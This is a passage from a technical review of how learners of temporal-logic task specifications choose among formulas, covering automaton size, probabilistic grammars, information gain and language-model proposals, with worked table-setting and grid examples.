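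The code for an automaton gives its number of states, its accepting states and its transitions from one state to another. Inputs that leave the state unchanged add nothing to the code's length. Transitions make up most of the length because each one specifies an input and two states.

A planner computes the likelihood from the map, assuming that the demonstrator favours actions that make success more likely. The evidence therefore includes the routes that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't. The test world is an 8×8 grid with lava, water, drying and recharge tiles, where the wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32 at each move. The agent must reach a recharge tile and avoid lava, and if it touches water, it must visit a drying tile before recharging. In one demonstration, the agent slips into the water and takes a detour to dry off, which is very unlikely if the rule is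 only "avoid lava and recharge".

DISS uses such detours to invent labelled examples for a minimal-automaton learner:

1. It finds the 20 smallest automata that agree with its current set of labelled paths, which starts empty, and draws one at random, favouring smaller ones.
2. It calculates how someone pursuing that rule would move, and which points along the demonstrations have the most effect on the surprise.
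3. It samples an alternative path that leaves a demonstration at one of these points, and reverses the label that the current automaton gives it. It chooses the path so that this change should make the demonstrations less surprising.
4. It adds the path to the set and repeats. It sometimes keeps an automaton with higher energy than the last one, to avoid getting stuck, and every ten rounds it returns to a good earlier set of labels.

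In the grid, step 3 labels the direct route from the water to the recharge tile as unacceptable. The smallest automata that agree with this label must reject that route while accepting other ways to recharge. This avoids the problem with "true" without asking the teacher for negative examples, but the invented labels are guesses that later rounds may have to correct.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they gave DISS a single incomplete demonstration and the knowledge that the task required recharging and avoiding lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the second, they gave it two complete demonstrations and let it return any automaton over the tile colours. Its energy dropped sharply at about round 15. In both experiments, the best automaton included the rule about drying off before recharging. DISS also reached low-energy automata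 faster than a search that tried automata in order of size, even though that search examined more distinct automata. So even with a size prior, the most probable rule can be far down the list of smallest rules.

The learned automata still differed from the true task, mostly on sequences that hardly affected behaviour on this map within the 15-step planning horizon. Many of these automata had exactly the same energy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that, for example, demonstrations on a map without lava cannot teach the agent to avoid lava.

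The choice of automaton also depended on preprocessing, not only on description length. Before learning, they removed plain white tiles from the labelled examples and merged repeated colours, which they say biases the search towards automata that don't count. This made a rule such as "spend two steps on the drying tile" unavailable, however short its description.

### One automaton or several

A year later, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, reran the grid task with a different representation. Their learner returns several small automata instead of one. A trace must be accepted by all of them, just as a formula whose clauses are joined with "and" requires every clause to hold.

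The change affected which rule was chosen. Their three joined automata matched the task exactly: reach a recharge tile, avoid lava, and after touching water, dry off before recharging. The single automaton from the 2021 study was too permissive, because it allowed the agent to visit different kinds of tile in an order the task forbids. The two versions needed similar amounts of time and similar numbers of invented examples.

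Lauffer and colleagues print the formula for description length, which suggests why this happened. For an automaton with m states, k accepting states and z transitions between different states, over an alphabet of s tile colours, the size is

$$3 + 2\ln m + 2\ln s + (k+1)\ln m + z\,(\ln s + 2\ln m)$$

For several automata, the formula adds up their sizes and subtracts the information they share. The table applies this formula to four ways of writing a rule for the grid, with four colours. The "shortcut" rule is the full task except that it accepts anything once the agent has recharged.

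| Rule | States | Transitions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Shortcut, one automaton | 4 | 6 | 36.3 |
| Full task, one automaton | 5 | 11 | 64.5 |
| Full task, three joined automata | 2, 2 and 3 | 1, 1 and 3 | 34.3 |

Splitting the full task doesn't change which traces it accepts, but it reduces the task's size by 30, which multiplies its prior probability by about ten trillion.

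Two demonstrations can't make up for a gap of that size. If the rule accepts everything, the planner models the agent as moving at random. With four possible moves at each of 15 steps, a demonstration then has a surprise of at most about 15 ln 4, or 21, apart from the effect of the wind. Another rule can therefore reduce the total surprise of two demonstrations by at most 42. As a single automaton, the full task has a penalty 59 higher than accepting everything, so it cannot have the lowest energy. The penalties for the shortcut and the joined version are only 31 and 29 higher, so a better fit to the demonstrations could offset them. These numbers come from the printed formula and not from the energies in either study, but they agree with the outcomes, which were a permissive rule from the single automaton and the exact rule from the joined ones.

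The representation also affects preferences about order. Suppose each of eight propositions marks the moment when someone puts down a particular piece of tableware. The formulas for "all eight in any order" and "all eight in this order" both have a tree size of 23. A single automaton needs 9 states for the fixed order but 256 for the free order, because it has to track which pieces are already down. A learner that prefers small automata would therefore favour the fixed order and could mistake the demonstrators' habits for rules. However, eight joined two-state automata can express the free order compactly.

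Splitting a rule into parts makes "smallest" harder to define. If sizes are compared part by part, two automata with three states each are neither smaller nor larger than a pair with two and four. Lauffer and colleagues' learner returns every solution for which no other solution is smaller by this comparison. When they insert the learner into DISS, they use the description-length formula to choose among these solutions.

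Their evidence from demonstrations covers one task on one grid, and that task is naturally a list of separate requirements. For a rule such as "either the plate goes first or there is no bowl", joining automata with "and" might not give a smaller representation.

### Learners that settle for a small formula

Since exact search is slow, many newer tools return a formula that is usually small but not guaranteed to be the smallest. Which formula they return also depends on the order in which they search.

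Scarlet, a tool by Raha and colleagues, searches for formulas that describe steps in the order they must occur. For an office robot, F(o ∧ F X c) means that the robot visits the office and later reaches the rubbish container. Scarlet starts with short sequences that have few propositions per step, then joins the promising ones with "and" and "or". It therefore finds sequences easily, but it cannot find formulas that contain "until". It keeps the smallest formula found so far, so the user can stop it at any time.

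Bathie and colleagues' tool, Bolt, first searches exhaustively through formulas up to size 8. When several formulas behave identically on the traces, it keeps only one, even though they may differ in meaning, and the search order determines which. If no formula fits, Bolt joins the formulas it has found with "and" and "or", and at each size it keeps the 100 combinations that classify the most traces correctly. As a last resort, it splits the traces into smaller groups, solves each group separately and joins the answers.

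Up to size 8, Bolt has the same preference as an exact learner. Above size 8, it favours combinations of small temporal parts. It could build f4 this way, because the three parts of f4 have sizes 4, 2 and 3. But it could not build the lift rule from Dwyer's catalogue as written, with its five nested "until" operators. It could at most find a combination that agrees with that rule on the available traces.

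In a test on 15,595 tasks with a one-minute time limit, Bolt solved 14,374 and Scarlet 11,468. Bolt's formulas were no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. Bathie and colleagues measured only speed and size, so these results don't show how often Bolt recovered the rule that generated the traces. Ho and colleagues use Bolt inside their own learner, and they too need its formula only to separate the two groups correctly.

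A more practical test is to act on the learned rule. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) used Bolt to learn the rules of simple games and built players from the results. In one game, the player must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The smallest formula that separated wins from losses was often just "eventually reach the goal". This formula classified every trace correctly but gave the player no reason to avoid the holes.

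They changed the preference by searching for two formulas that each separate wins from losses, the smallest of the form "eventually X" and the smallest of the form "always Y". The player then has to satisfy both. With two wins and two losses, the "always" formula was "never move up", and the resulting player walked straight down into a hole. After they added this failure to the data, Bolt returned a rule that mentioned two of the three holes, and adding one more failure produced the correct rule. With 24 traces, players built this way won all 50 test games on lakes with new layouts.

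In another game, the player has to walk around a cliff. When every training board had a cliff one row high, the learned player won 17 of 50 games on boards with other dimensions. Its rule referred to the row containing the goal instead of the height of the cliff. On the training boards, "in the goal's row" and "below the top of the cliff" described the same squares. Each condition is a single comparison, so a preference for short formulas favored neither. After training on boards with different cliff heights, where the two conditions described different squares, the player won all 50 games.

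## How does a probabilistic grammar assign probability to every formula?

A prior based on counting symbols penalizes "always" and "eventually" equally, although a designer may have good reason to expect more goals than prohibitions, or the reverse. A probabilistic grammar lets the designer weight the two operators separately. It is a set of rewriting rules, each with a probability, that generates formulas at random. The formulas it can generate are the support of the prior, and the chance of generating each one is its prior probability.

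### A grammar for laying the table

Generation starts with a single blank, written φ, and fills every blank with one of these options until none are left:

| Rule | Probability | New blanks |
|---|---|---|
| φ → a, b or c | 0.4 (0.133 each) | 0 |
| φ → ¬φ | 0.15 | 1 |
| φ → F φ | 0.15 | 1 |
| φ → G φ | 0.1 | 1 |
| φ → φ ∧ φ | 0.1 | 2 |
| φ → φ U φ | 0.1 | 2 |

Each choice ignores the rest of the formula, which is what "context-free" means in the full name, probabilistic context-free grammar. The probability of a formula is therefore the product of the probabilities of the rules that generate it. Brence, Todorovski and Džeroski (2020), in *Probabilistic Grammars for Equation Discovery*, use the same product for arithmetic expressions. For two of the table-setting candidates, f2 = F a ∧ F b and f3 = (¬b U a) ∧ F b, it gives

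$$P(f_2) = 0.1 \times 0.15^2 \times 0.133^2 \approx 0.00004$$

$$P(f_3) = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.15^2 \times 0.133^3 \approx 0.00000053$$

so f2 is 75 times as probable as f3. The simpler f1 has a probability of 0.02, and f4 about one in nine billion.

The choice of symbols matters as much as their probabilities. The list f5 has probability zero because this grammar has no X, and without X no formula can distinguish a trace from a copy in which one step lasts longer. The grammar also has no symbol for "true". The equivalent formula ¬(a ∧ ¬a) has a probability of only 0.00004, the same as f2, whereas "true" had a prior probability of 9% under the eleven-symbol code in the previous section.

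### When generation never ends

Filling a blank creates 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 2 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8 new blanks on average. After n rounds, the expected number of blanks is 0.8ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so generation ends with probability one and the probabilities of all the formulas add up to one. The average formula has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 symbols. Single propositions receive 40% of the probability, and formulas with more than ten symbols receive 12%.

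Suppose the designer wants more compound formulas, and doubles the probabilities of "and" and "until" to 0.2 each, taking the difference from the propositions, which fall to 0.2. Each blank now creates 1.2 new ones. The chance q that generation ends from one blank satisfies

$$q = 0.2 + 0.4\,q + 0.4\,q^2$$

because the blank either becomes a proposition, or creates one blank that must end, or creates two that must both end. The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct, so half of all attempts run forever. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2012), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars*, give the first polynomial-time method for approximating this number for any such grammar.

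With these weights, half the draws never end and are wasted, but the rest have the same distribution as before. A formula always has one more proposition than it has binary operators, so doubling the weight of those operators and halving the weight of the propositions halves the probability of every formula, and the formulas' relative probabilities don't change.

When each blank creates exactly one new blank on average, generation still ends with probability one, but the average formula is infinitely long. In a grammar equivalent to an example from Etessami and colleagues, each blank is equally likely to stop or split in two. With this grammar, about one attempt in 500 is still unfinished after 1,000 rounds.

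Primožič, Todorovski and Petković (2022) point out in *P(Expression|Grammar)* that the probabilities of all formulas can sum to less than one, because a derivation may never stop. Brence and colleagues' claim that the total is one for any grammar whose rule probabilities sum to one for each nonterminal is therefore too strong. The shortfall matters when a program draws formulas from the grammar, but not when it searches for the MAP formula.

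If a grammar has several kinds of blank, the test uses a table of how many blanks of each kind are created, on average, by filling a blank of each kind. Generation ends with probability one if the table's largest eigenvalue is below one. *Conditions on Consistency of Probabilistic Tree Adjoining Grammars* applies this test to a related family of grammars, using the same theory of family trees that die out or grow forever.

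### A separate price for each operator

Taking negative base-2 logarithms turns the product into a sum of bits. In this grammar, ¬ and F contribute 2.7 bits each, a specific proposition contributes 2.9, and G, "and" and "until" contribute 3.3 each. The total is 14.6 bits for f2 and 20.8 for f3. As in the eleven-symbol code, every extra symbol increases the total, so the prior needs no separate size penalty.

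Brence and colleagues show that a rule probability directly controls this preference. Their smallest grammar builds sums of variables and adds another term with probability p. Expressions with one term therefore have a total probability of 1 − p, those with two have p(1 − p), and so on. A learner that instead treats all expressions up to some height as equally likely will mostly draw the tallest, because there are many more of them.

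When the grammar's rules have unequal probabilities, a longer formula can rank above a shorter one. In the earlier choice between G a ("the plate stays throughout") and a U b ("the plate stays until the bowl arrives"), G a ranked first by size. It also ranks first under the worked grammar, by 7.5 to 1. If the designer lowers the probability of G below 0.013 and gives the difference to F, a U b ranks first instead. A designer who expects few permanent conditions in household tasks can therefore build that expectation into the prior.

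Good weights also shorten the search. A program needs 1/p draws on average to produce a formula of probability p, which is about 1.9 million draws for f3 as written. Brence and colleagues calculated the number of draws needed for 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. A learner can expect to find half of them in around 10⁶⁰ draws with a plain grammar and around 10¹⁰ with a probabilistic one.

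They also compared equal weights with weights they set by hand to match scientists' habits. The hand-set weights reduced the expected number of draws for 86 equations and increased it for 10. But when they drew 100,000 expressions per equation, each set of weights recovered about 36 of the 100 equations. For most equations the reduction was less than tenfold, which is small given that the number of draws needed varies by dozens of orders of magnitude.

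### Many formulas, one rule

The formula F a ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U a) means the same as f3, because its F a is redundant. It has ten symbols instead of seven, and the grammar gives it 1/500 of f3's probability. Longer versions like this one add little to the rule's total probability, so equally short versions matter more. Swapping the two halves of f3 gives one such version, ¬b U (a ∧ F b) is another, and swapping a and F b inside the parentheses gives a third. Including f3, at least four equally probable formulas with seven symbols express the same rule, while f2's rule has only two formulas with five symbols. Counting only these, the odds in favor of f2's rule are 37.5 to 1 instead of 75 to 1.

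The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the formulas that mean the same thing. Primožič and colleagues do this exactly for linear expressions, and their method carries over to a small LTL grammar that only lists goals. Let the grammar start with one "eventually" clause and add another with probability 1/2 each time, choosing a, b or c with equal probability. The same goal can appear repeatedly, and in any order:

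| Rule | Shortest version, one order | All versions |
|---|---|---|
| F a | 0.167 | 0.2 |
| F a ∧ F b | 0.028 | 0.1 |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 0.0046 | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. Formulas that mention only a have a total probability of 0.2, as do those that mention only b, and formulas that mention nothing except a and b have 0.5. Subtracting the first two totals from the third leaves 0.1 for formulas that mention both. A single formula with one goal is 36 times as probable as a single formula with three, but the one-goal rule is only twice as probable as the three-goal rule when all versions of each rule are counted. Most of the apparent preference for simplicity comes from dividing the longer rule's probability among its many versions.

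Exact sums are rarely this easy to compute. Primožič and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute them for every grammar of algebraic expressions. Their proof depends on the difficulty of recognising functions that are zero everywhere, so it doesn't apply to LTL, where software can check whether two formulas are equivalent. In LTL, the sums are difficult because there are so many formulas. A program could list every formula up to size 10 and add up the probabilities of those equivalent to f3, but the unlisted formulas would still account for 12% of the probability, more than 50,000 times the total for f3's four short versions.

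Converting each rule to a canonical form, one agreed way of writing it, avoids repeated work. Brence and colleagues convert every expression they draw this way and find that only about 30% of their draws are distinct. The prior depends on how the program handles duplicates. If it counts them, the counts estimate the summed probability of each rule's versions. If it discards them and keeps the probability of only one version, it underweights rules with many versions.

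PriTL, the tool presented in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025), discards duplicates as it searches. It rewrites formulas with rules such as "F F p means F p", and rejects an "and" or "or" whose two sides are equivalent or exact opposites. These checks, as described, would not remove the extra F a from the ten-symbol version of f3, because F a and ¬b U a are neither equivalent nor exact opposites. In a search by size, this duplicate only adds time, since the shorter version comes up first, but in a probabilistic prior it changes the odds.

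Designers can also avoid duplicates by building a grammar in which each rule can be written in only one way. Primožič and colleagues give one for linear expressions that takes the variables in a fixed order and either includes or skips each one. Shah and colleagues' model handles its global and eventual clauses similarly. The drawback is a much smaller set of possible rules.

### Measuring prior knowledge on behaviour

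Another remedy is to put the prior on traces rather than on formulas. In *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018) start with a probability for every possible trace, taken for example from a model of how the weather usually changes from day to day. They then look for a formula that adds information beyond this model. In their opening example, they compare two weather rules that fit the recent data and prefer the one that departs further from the old pattern.

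Let γ be the probability that a trace satisfies the formula under the prior, and β the share of the observed traces that do. For traces of length L, the information gain is

$$I = \frac{1}{L}\left(\beta \log\frac{\beta}{\gamma} + (1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the updated and original distributions over traces, divided by the length. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Equivalent formulas have the same β and γ, so they have the same gain.

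*Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* reports a test on 100 simulated traces with planted anomalies. The best single-operator formula held in 63% of the traces, compared with 14% expected under the prior. Another formula held in 99%, but its gain was only a third as large because 78% was already expected under the prior.

When every demonstration satisfies the formula, β is 1 and the gain is log(1/γ) divided by L. If all three-step traces are equally likely beforehand, the gain is 0.29 bits per step for f3, 1.29 for f4 and 3 for f5, the same ranking as the size principle gives. Information gain therefore plays the role of a likelihood, and maximizing it would still select f5 without a further constraint. Xu and colleagues limit the number of connectives in the formula, so the result again depends on how people write it.

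A realistic model of behaviour changes the ranking in useful ways. For example, Shah and colleagues' learner mistook a habit of placing the fork before the spoon for a rule. If the prior over traces came from watching people lay tables without instructions, and they put the fork first as often as the demonstrators did, the gain from the fork-before-spoon clause would be zero.

The same property can make real rules hard to detect. A robot must avoid collisions even if they are rare. But if collisions happen at only 1% of steps anyway, their absence is expected, so adding "no collision" to f3 raises the gain by only about 0.015 bits per step. If they happened at half of steps, it would raise the gain by 1 bit per step.

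### Learning the weights from a corpus

Brence and colleagues chose their default weights by intuition and preliminary experiments. A designer with a collection of formulas can instead count how often each rule occurs. For example, the 429 specifications from Dwyer's survey used earlier contain 2,354 symbols when written with the worked grammar's operators, which express "if P then S" as ¬(P ∧ ¬S). The resulting weights are 0.32 for propositions, 0.26 for ¬, 0.17 for G, 0.12 each for F and ∧, and 0.01 for "until".

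Counting like this guarantees that generation ends with probability one. Every symbol in a formula except the first fills a blank that another symbol created, so a corpus always averages fewer than one blank per symbol. Here the average is 0.82.

The learned prior still matches the corpus's formula frequencies poorly. The survey's frequencies made the response rule G(a → F b) ten times as probable as F b. Under the learned grammar, F b is about 6,600 times as probable as G(a → F b), even though more than half the corpus consists of response rules. The grammar fills each blank independently, so it can't capture the tendency of G, ¬, "and" and F to occur together in the response rule. Adding the whole response template as a single rule would fix this case, and grammars with more kinds of blank could capture some of the other regularities. Both changes require someone to choose which patterns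 to keep before counting.

### Averaging over the weights

Without a corpus, a designer can treat the weights as unknown. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) does this in Rational Rules, a model of how people learn categories. The model averages over all possible settings of the weights, with each setting equally likely.

The average gives each choice of a rule probability (times the rule has been used + 1) / (choices so far + number of rules). The worked grammar has six rules, so the symbols of f2 have probabilities 1/6 for "and", 1/7 for the first F, 1/8 for the first proposition, 2/9 for the second F and 2/10 for the second proposition. Choosing a and b as the propositions multiplies the product of these by 1/3 and 1/4, which gives about 0.000011. f2 is now 220 times as probable as f3, instead of 75 times.

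Each use of an operator makes it more probable later in the formula. The second F has probability 2/9, but G in the same place would have probability 1/9, so F a ∧ F b is twice as probable as F a ∧ G b even though the designer expressed no preference between F and G. Goodman and colleagues use the same effect to explain why people concentrate on a few features of an object. A robot could carry the counts from one task to the next, so that operators common in a household's earlier rules would be more probable in later ones.

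When the six LTL rules are equally likely, a blank creates 7/6 new blanks on average, so averaging over rule probabilities includes many settings under which generation may never end. The Rational Rules grammar mostly avoids this problem because it builds only lists. A definition is a list of alternatives, and each alternative is a list of conditions such as "feature 1 is absent".

### What the fit to human data showed

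Rational Rules combines this prior with a likelihood that falls by a constant factor for each example the rule misclassifies. It predicts people's answers by averaging over the rules in the posterior. In a classic experiment with nine labelled examples described by four yes/no features, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how people classified the sixteen possible objects. Goodman and colleagues fitted only one parameter to these data, the probability that an example is an exception.

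The model's fit varied more in other experiments. In one, it explained 95% of the variation after full training but 69% after the first round. In another, which used continuous features, it explained 82%. The model also reproduced the order of difficulty of six well-known categories, predicting error rates from 0% for the easiest to 48% for the hardest.

Those experiments showed people at least half of the possible objects, so Goodman and colleagues ran a harder test. They showed 47 students drawings of amoeba-like creatures for 15 to 30 seconds, with three to six members of a species and two non-members. Each creature had seven yes/no features, and the students then classified all 128 possible creatures. With its settings fixed in advance, the model predicted the answers better than chance in 85% of the 140 runs. Where responses were consistent enough to identify a rule, most people seemed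 to use only one or two features.

This is good evidence that people generalise as if they preferred short rules, but weaker evidence for this particular grammar. A competing model called RULEX, which builds rules and exceptions by rough heuristics, matched the 98%, though with nine adjustable parameters. The categories were also defined without temporal operators, so the experiments don't show which rules about order people would find simple. Because the experiments measured what learners guess from examples, such a prior might suit a teacher who expects a robot to guess as a person would, but real task rules could still be longer than people's first guesses.

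### Grammars in current LTL learners

Current learners often use grammars without probabilities. PriTL is one example, although its output contains probabilities. Its inputs are Markov chains (models of systems that behave partly at random) labelled as good or bad. In a typical result, the probability that the robot collects coffee and takes it to the office is at least 0.9, and so is the probability that it never touches a decoration. These numbers describe how often a system satisfies a formula, not how plausible the formula was beforehand.

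PriTL's grammar only sets the order in which formulas are enumerated. Like Neider and Gavran's solver, the tool searches formulas in order of increasing size, but it stops at a maximum size and a maximum number of nested temporal operators. Roy and colleagues justify the nesting limit by noting that formulas nested more than three deep are hard to interpret and uncommon in standard patterns. Formulas beyond either limit have zero probability. Within the limits, the tool ranks formulas of the same size equally and returns a smallest one that classifies every chain correctly.

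*Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference* (2023) uses a grammar to encode what the user already knows about the formula's structure. The user fixes some of the formula's symbols and lists the permitted options for the others, such as "F or G". The rules printed in the paper have no probabilities, so they restrict the search without ranking the options. The restriction is imperfect, because the grammar can generate formulas that break the structure the user specified.

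PriTL needs only an ordering of formulas, since it accepts no formula that misclassifies an example. Rule probabilities, whether the designer sets them, counts them in a corpus or takes them from a language model, would let it try likelier formulas of the same size first. They become essential when a learner tolerates wrong labels or uses the size principle, because it must then decide whether a better fit justifies choosing f3 over f2. That choice depends on whether the odds against f3 are 37 to 1, 75 to 1 or 220 to 1.

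## Can a language model supply the candidate formulas or the prior?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to assign probabilities to the next word or symbol. That text describes plates, bowls and collisions, and mostly presents collisions as something to avoid. The priors covered so far lack this knowledge unless a designer enters it by hand. A language model could favour "no collision" before any demonstration, based on the word "collision" alone.

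Researchers use language models in four ways, with different effects on the prior:

| Use | What it restricts | What it weights | If the model never writes the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating an instruction | The answer, to the formula the model writes | Usually nothing | The rule is lost unless a person corrects the output |
| Proposing candidates for the traces to check | The candidates, to the model's proposals and any repairs of them | Nothing directly, unless the method counts repeats | The rule is lost unless a repair reaches it |
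| Supplying rule weights for a grammar | Nothing beyond the grammar itself | Each operator and proposition | The rule stays possible but may become much less probable |
| Scoring formulas by the model's own probability | Nothing, but another method must find the candidates | Every candidate | The rule can still win if the other method finds it |

### Translating an instruction into a formula

The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) treats translating text and learning from examples as separate routes to a specification. Translation needs clear and comprehensive documentation, as Ho and colleagues point out, but many engineers have only logs. Accepting a translation without question puts all the prior probability on one formula, and no demonstration can change that.

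Published accuracy figures don't justify so much confidence. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) translates requirements into LTL with small open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Its best version retrieves similar solved examples, blocks symbols that would break LTL's grammar and returns parsing errors to the model. It translated 78.6% of 70 requirements correctly. On 36 harder sentences it scored 75.0%, but only 50.0% without the stored examples that resembled the test sentences.

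The stored examples also act as a hidden prior over readings of an ambiguous sentence. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could apply when both a and b are false or when at least one is. The system chose the "at least one" reading when the store contained a near-identical example, and the "both" reading when it didn't. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula attached to the stored example, the system's output changed to match.

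Automatic checks catch few errors of meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of the translations passed checks that they were valid LTL, that some trace could satisfy them, and that they weren't trivial. Only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula, so at most a third of the translations that passed were correct. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general models from 2024, scored between 7% and 15% on the same test, though newer models may well do better.

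Demonstrations can rule out a mistranslation only if they violate it. "The bowl follows the plate" could be translated as G(a → F b) or as f3, (¬b U a) ∧ F b, and the usual demonstration ∅, {a}, {a, b} satisfies both. A designer could treat the translation as uncertain evidence. If the translator is right about half the time, the designer could give the translated formula half the prior probability and spread the other half over formulas from a set of templates or a grammar. Inference could then continue even if a demonstration contradicted the translation.

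### Proposing formulas for the traces to check

Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, combine a written explanation with traces. Their tool, Janaka, works in four steps:

1. It gives GPT-4 the traces, the explanation and some notes on LTL syntax, and asks for five formulas that satisfy every trace and match the explanation.
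2. It calculates how well each formula fits the traces, using one of two scores. One of them adapts the score of Afzal and colleagues described earlier. If a formula passes a threshold, Janaka returns it.
3. Otherwise, it takes the best formulas and turns each of their symbols into a blank with probability 0.2. Some blanks can take a small new subformula.
4. A constraint solver fills the blanks to get the highest score.

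In one case, the explanation was that a user who logs in stays logged in until they log out or the session expires. The intended formula was G(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))), where p means "logs in", q "stays logged in", r "expires" and s "logs out". GPT-4 wrote F(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))), which differs only in beginning with "eventually" instead of "always". Janaka's repair was G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))), which restores the outer "always" but replaces "next" with a second "always".

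Gupta and colleagues tested 17 cases. For each, they started from a known formula, generated traces from it and wrote a description by hand. They judged the final formula sufficient to express the original in 16 cases. In the other case, GPT-4 produced nothing useful to repair. They found that the repair had improved GPT-4's formula in 12 cases.

They also removed each source of information in turn. With the traces but no explanation, GPT-4 struggled to produce any useful formula. Adding traces to the explanation improved its formulas in 10 cases and made no difference in 3. The solver found nothing useful within its time limit when it started from an empty template instead of GPT-4's proposals. The results therefore depended largely on the explanation, and the study provides little evidence that a language model can guess a rule from demonstrations and common sense alone.

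"Sufficient" is also a generous standard. None of the ten repaired formulas printed in the paper, two for each of five cases, is equivalent to the original. This is partly because the version of the score based on Afzal and colleagues' work can, like theirs, reward extra uses of "always". In one case, replacing "next" with "always" raised the score from 8.99 to 36.11, although the original formula had neither operator in that position. The cases were fairly hard, though, because Gupta and colleagues left out formulas from an earlier paper that GPT-4 had solved easily.

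The repair step extends the support only to formulas near the proposals. If two particular symbols in a proposal are wrong, the step blanks both in only 4% of runs. Repeated runs raise the chance of blanking both, but they still can't produce a rule with a quite different structure.

Little other work seems to have tried this with temporal logic. Neider and Roy's table of methods for learning LTL from traces includes two based on graph neural networks and none based on a language model. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose specifications for walking robots in parametric STL, which leaves numbers such as time limits open. The model supplies the template, and fitting the numbers afterwards cannot correct its structure if that is wrong.

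### Why a proposal distribution is not a prior

Given a prompt, a language model writes each formula with some frequency, and these frequencies form a proposal distribution q. The prior p gives the probability, before any demonstrations, that each formula is the rule. The two can differ widely. For example, a model may often write a formula because similar ones are common in textbooks or because it resembles an example in the prompt.

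Importance weighting corrects for the difference. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, describes it for concepts that a language model proposes in English, and the same calculation applies to LTL. Each sampled formula φ gets the weight

$$w(\varphi) = \frac{p(\varphi)\,P(D \mid \varphi)}{q(\varphi \mid D)}$$

Dividing by q corrects for how often the model writes the formula. The notation is q(φ | D) because the prompt may include the demonstrations.

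Take three candidates for the table: f2 (plate and bowl, any order), f3 (plate first) and f4 (plate first, no collision). Suppose the designer's prior is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. By the size principle, the usual demonstration is 1.4 times as probable under f3 as under f2, and 11.2 times as probable under f4. With f2's likelihood set to 1, a typical set of 100 samples gives:

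| Formula | Samples | Weight of each sample | Total weight | Corrected posterior | Uncorrected (samples × likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f2 | 10 | 0.6 × 1 / 0.1 = 6 | 60 | 28% | 1% |
| f3 | 20 | 0.3 × 1.4 / 0.2 = 2.1 | 42 | 20% | 3% |
| f4 | 70 | 0.1 × 11.2 / 0.7 = 1.6 | 112 | 52% | 95% |

If the prompt included the demonstrations, the uncorrected column also counts them twice, once through the model's choice of formulas and once through the likelihood.

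A simpler system samples formulas, discards any that a demonstration violates and keeps the rest. Among the survivors, φ appears with frequency

$$\frac{q(\varphi)}{\sum_{\psi \text{ fits } D} q(\psi)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with the plain likelihood and q in place of the prior. All three formulas fit the demonstration, so filtering leaves their shares at 10%, 20% and 70%, and the designer's preference for f2 has no effect. If the system returns the most frequent surviving formula, it is in effect using the model's proposal distribution as its prior, even if no one intended that.

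Importance weighting requires the value of q, but Ellis notes that GPT-4 did not provide it. He instead lists each distinct proposal once and weights it by p times the likelihood. In the example, this gives the correct posterior of 28% for f2, 20% for f3 and 52% for f4 once each formula has been proposed. But five independent draws would miss f2 59% of the time, and the posterior would then be 27% for f3 and 73% for f4.

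Neither method can recover a formula that the model never writes, and rare formulas make importance weights unreliable. Suppose a fourth formula has half of f2's prior and the same likelihood, and the model writes it once in 1,000 draws. Its correct posterior is about 12%. A set of 100 draws misses it 90% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. If it appears once, that draw has a weight of 300, more than all the others combined, and the estimate is about 58%.

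### Rule weights from a model's samples

A model's samples can be useful even when none of them is right. Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *HYSYNTH*, show this for program synthesis, where the task is to find a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Their method would carry over directly to LTL. They ask GPT-4o for 100 programs, count how often each grammar rule R occurs, and set

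$$p(R) = \frac{\text{count}(R) + \alpha}{\text{total count} + \alpha \times \text{number of rules}}$$

with α usually 1, so that every rule keeps some probability. A search then tries programs in roughly decreasing order of probability until one reproduces all the examples.

The search solved 58% of 299 tasks with weights from GPT-4o and 40% with equal weights. GPT-4o's own programs solved 2%. On text-editing tasks, GPT-4o solved none by itself, but its weights let the search solve about five times as many as equal weights did. GPT-4o's sampled programs tend to contain the right operators in the wrong arrangement. Using 10 samples instead of 100 reduced the number of solved tasks by at most five in each of the three domains.

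For the example in the table, suppose the model returns ten formulas, all of them f2 (F a ∧ F b). In the six-rule grammar from the previous section, these use the proposition rule 20 times, F 20 times and "and" 10 times. With α at 1, "until" and "not" each get probability 1/56. If the three propositions share their probability equally, f2 becomes about 9,400 times as probable as f3, compared with 75 times under the hand-set weights. With the size principle, f3 would then need 28 three-step demonstrations, rather than 13, to overtake f2.

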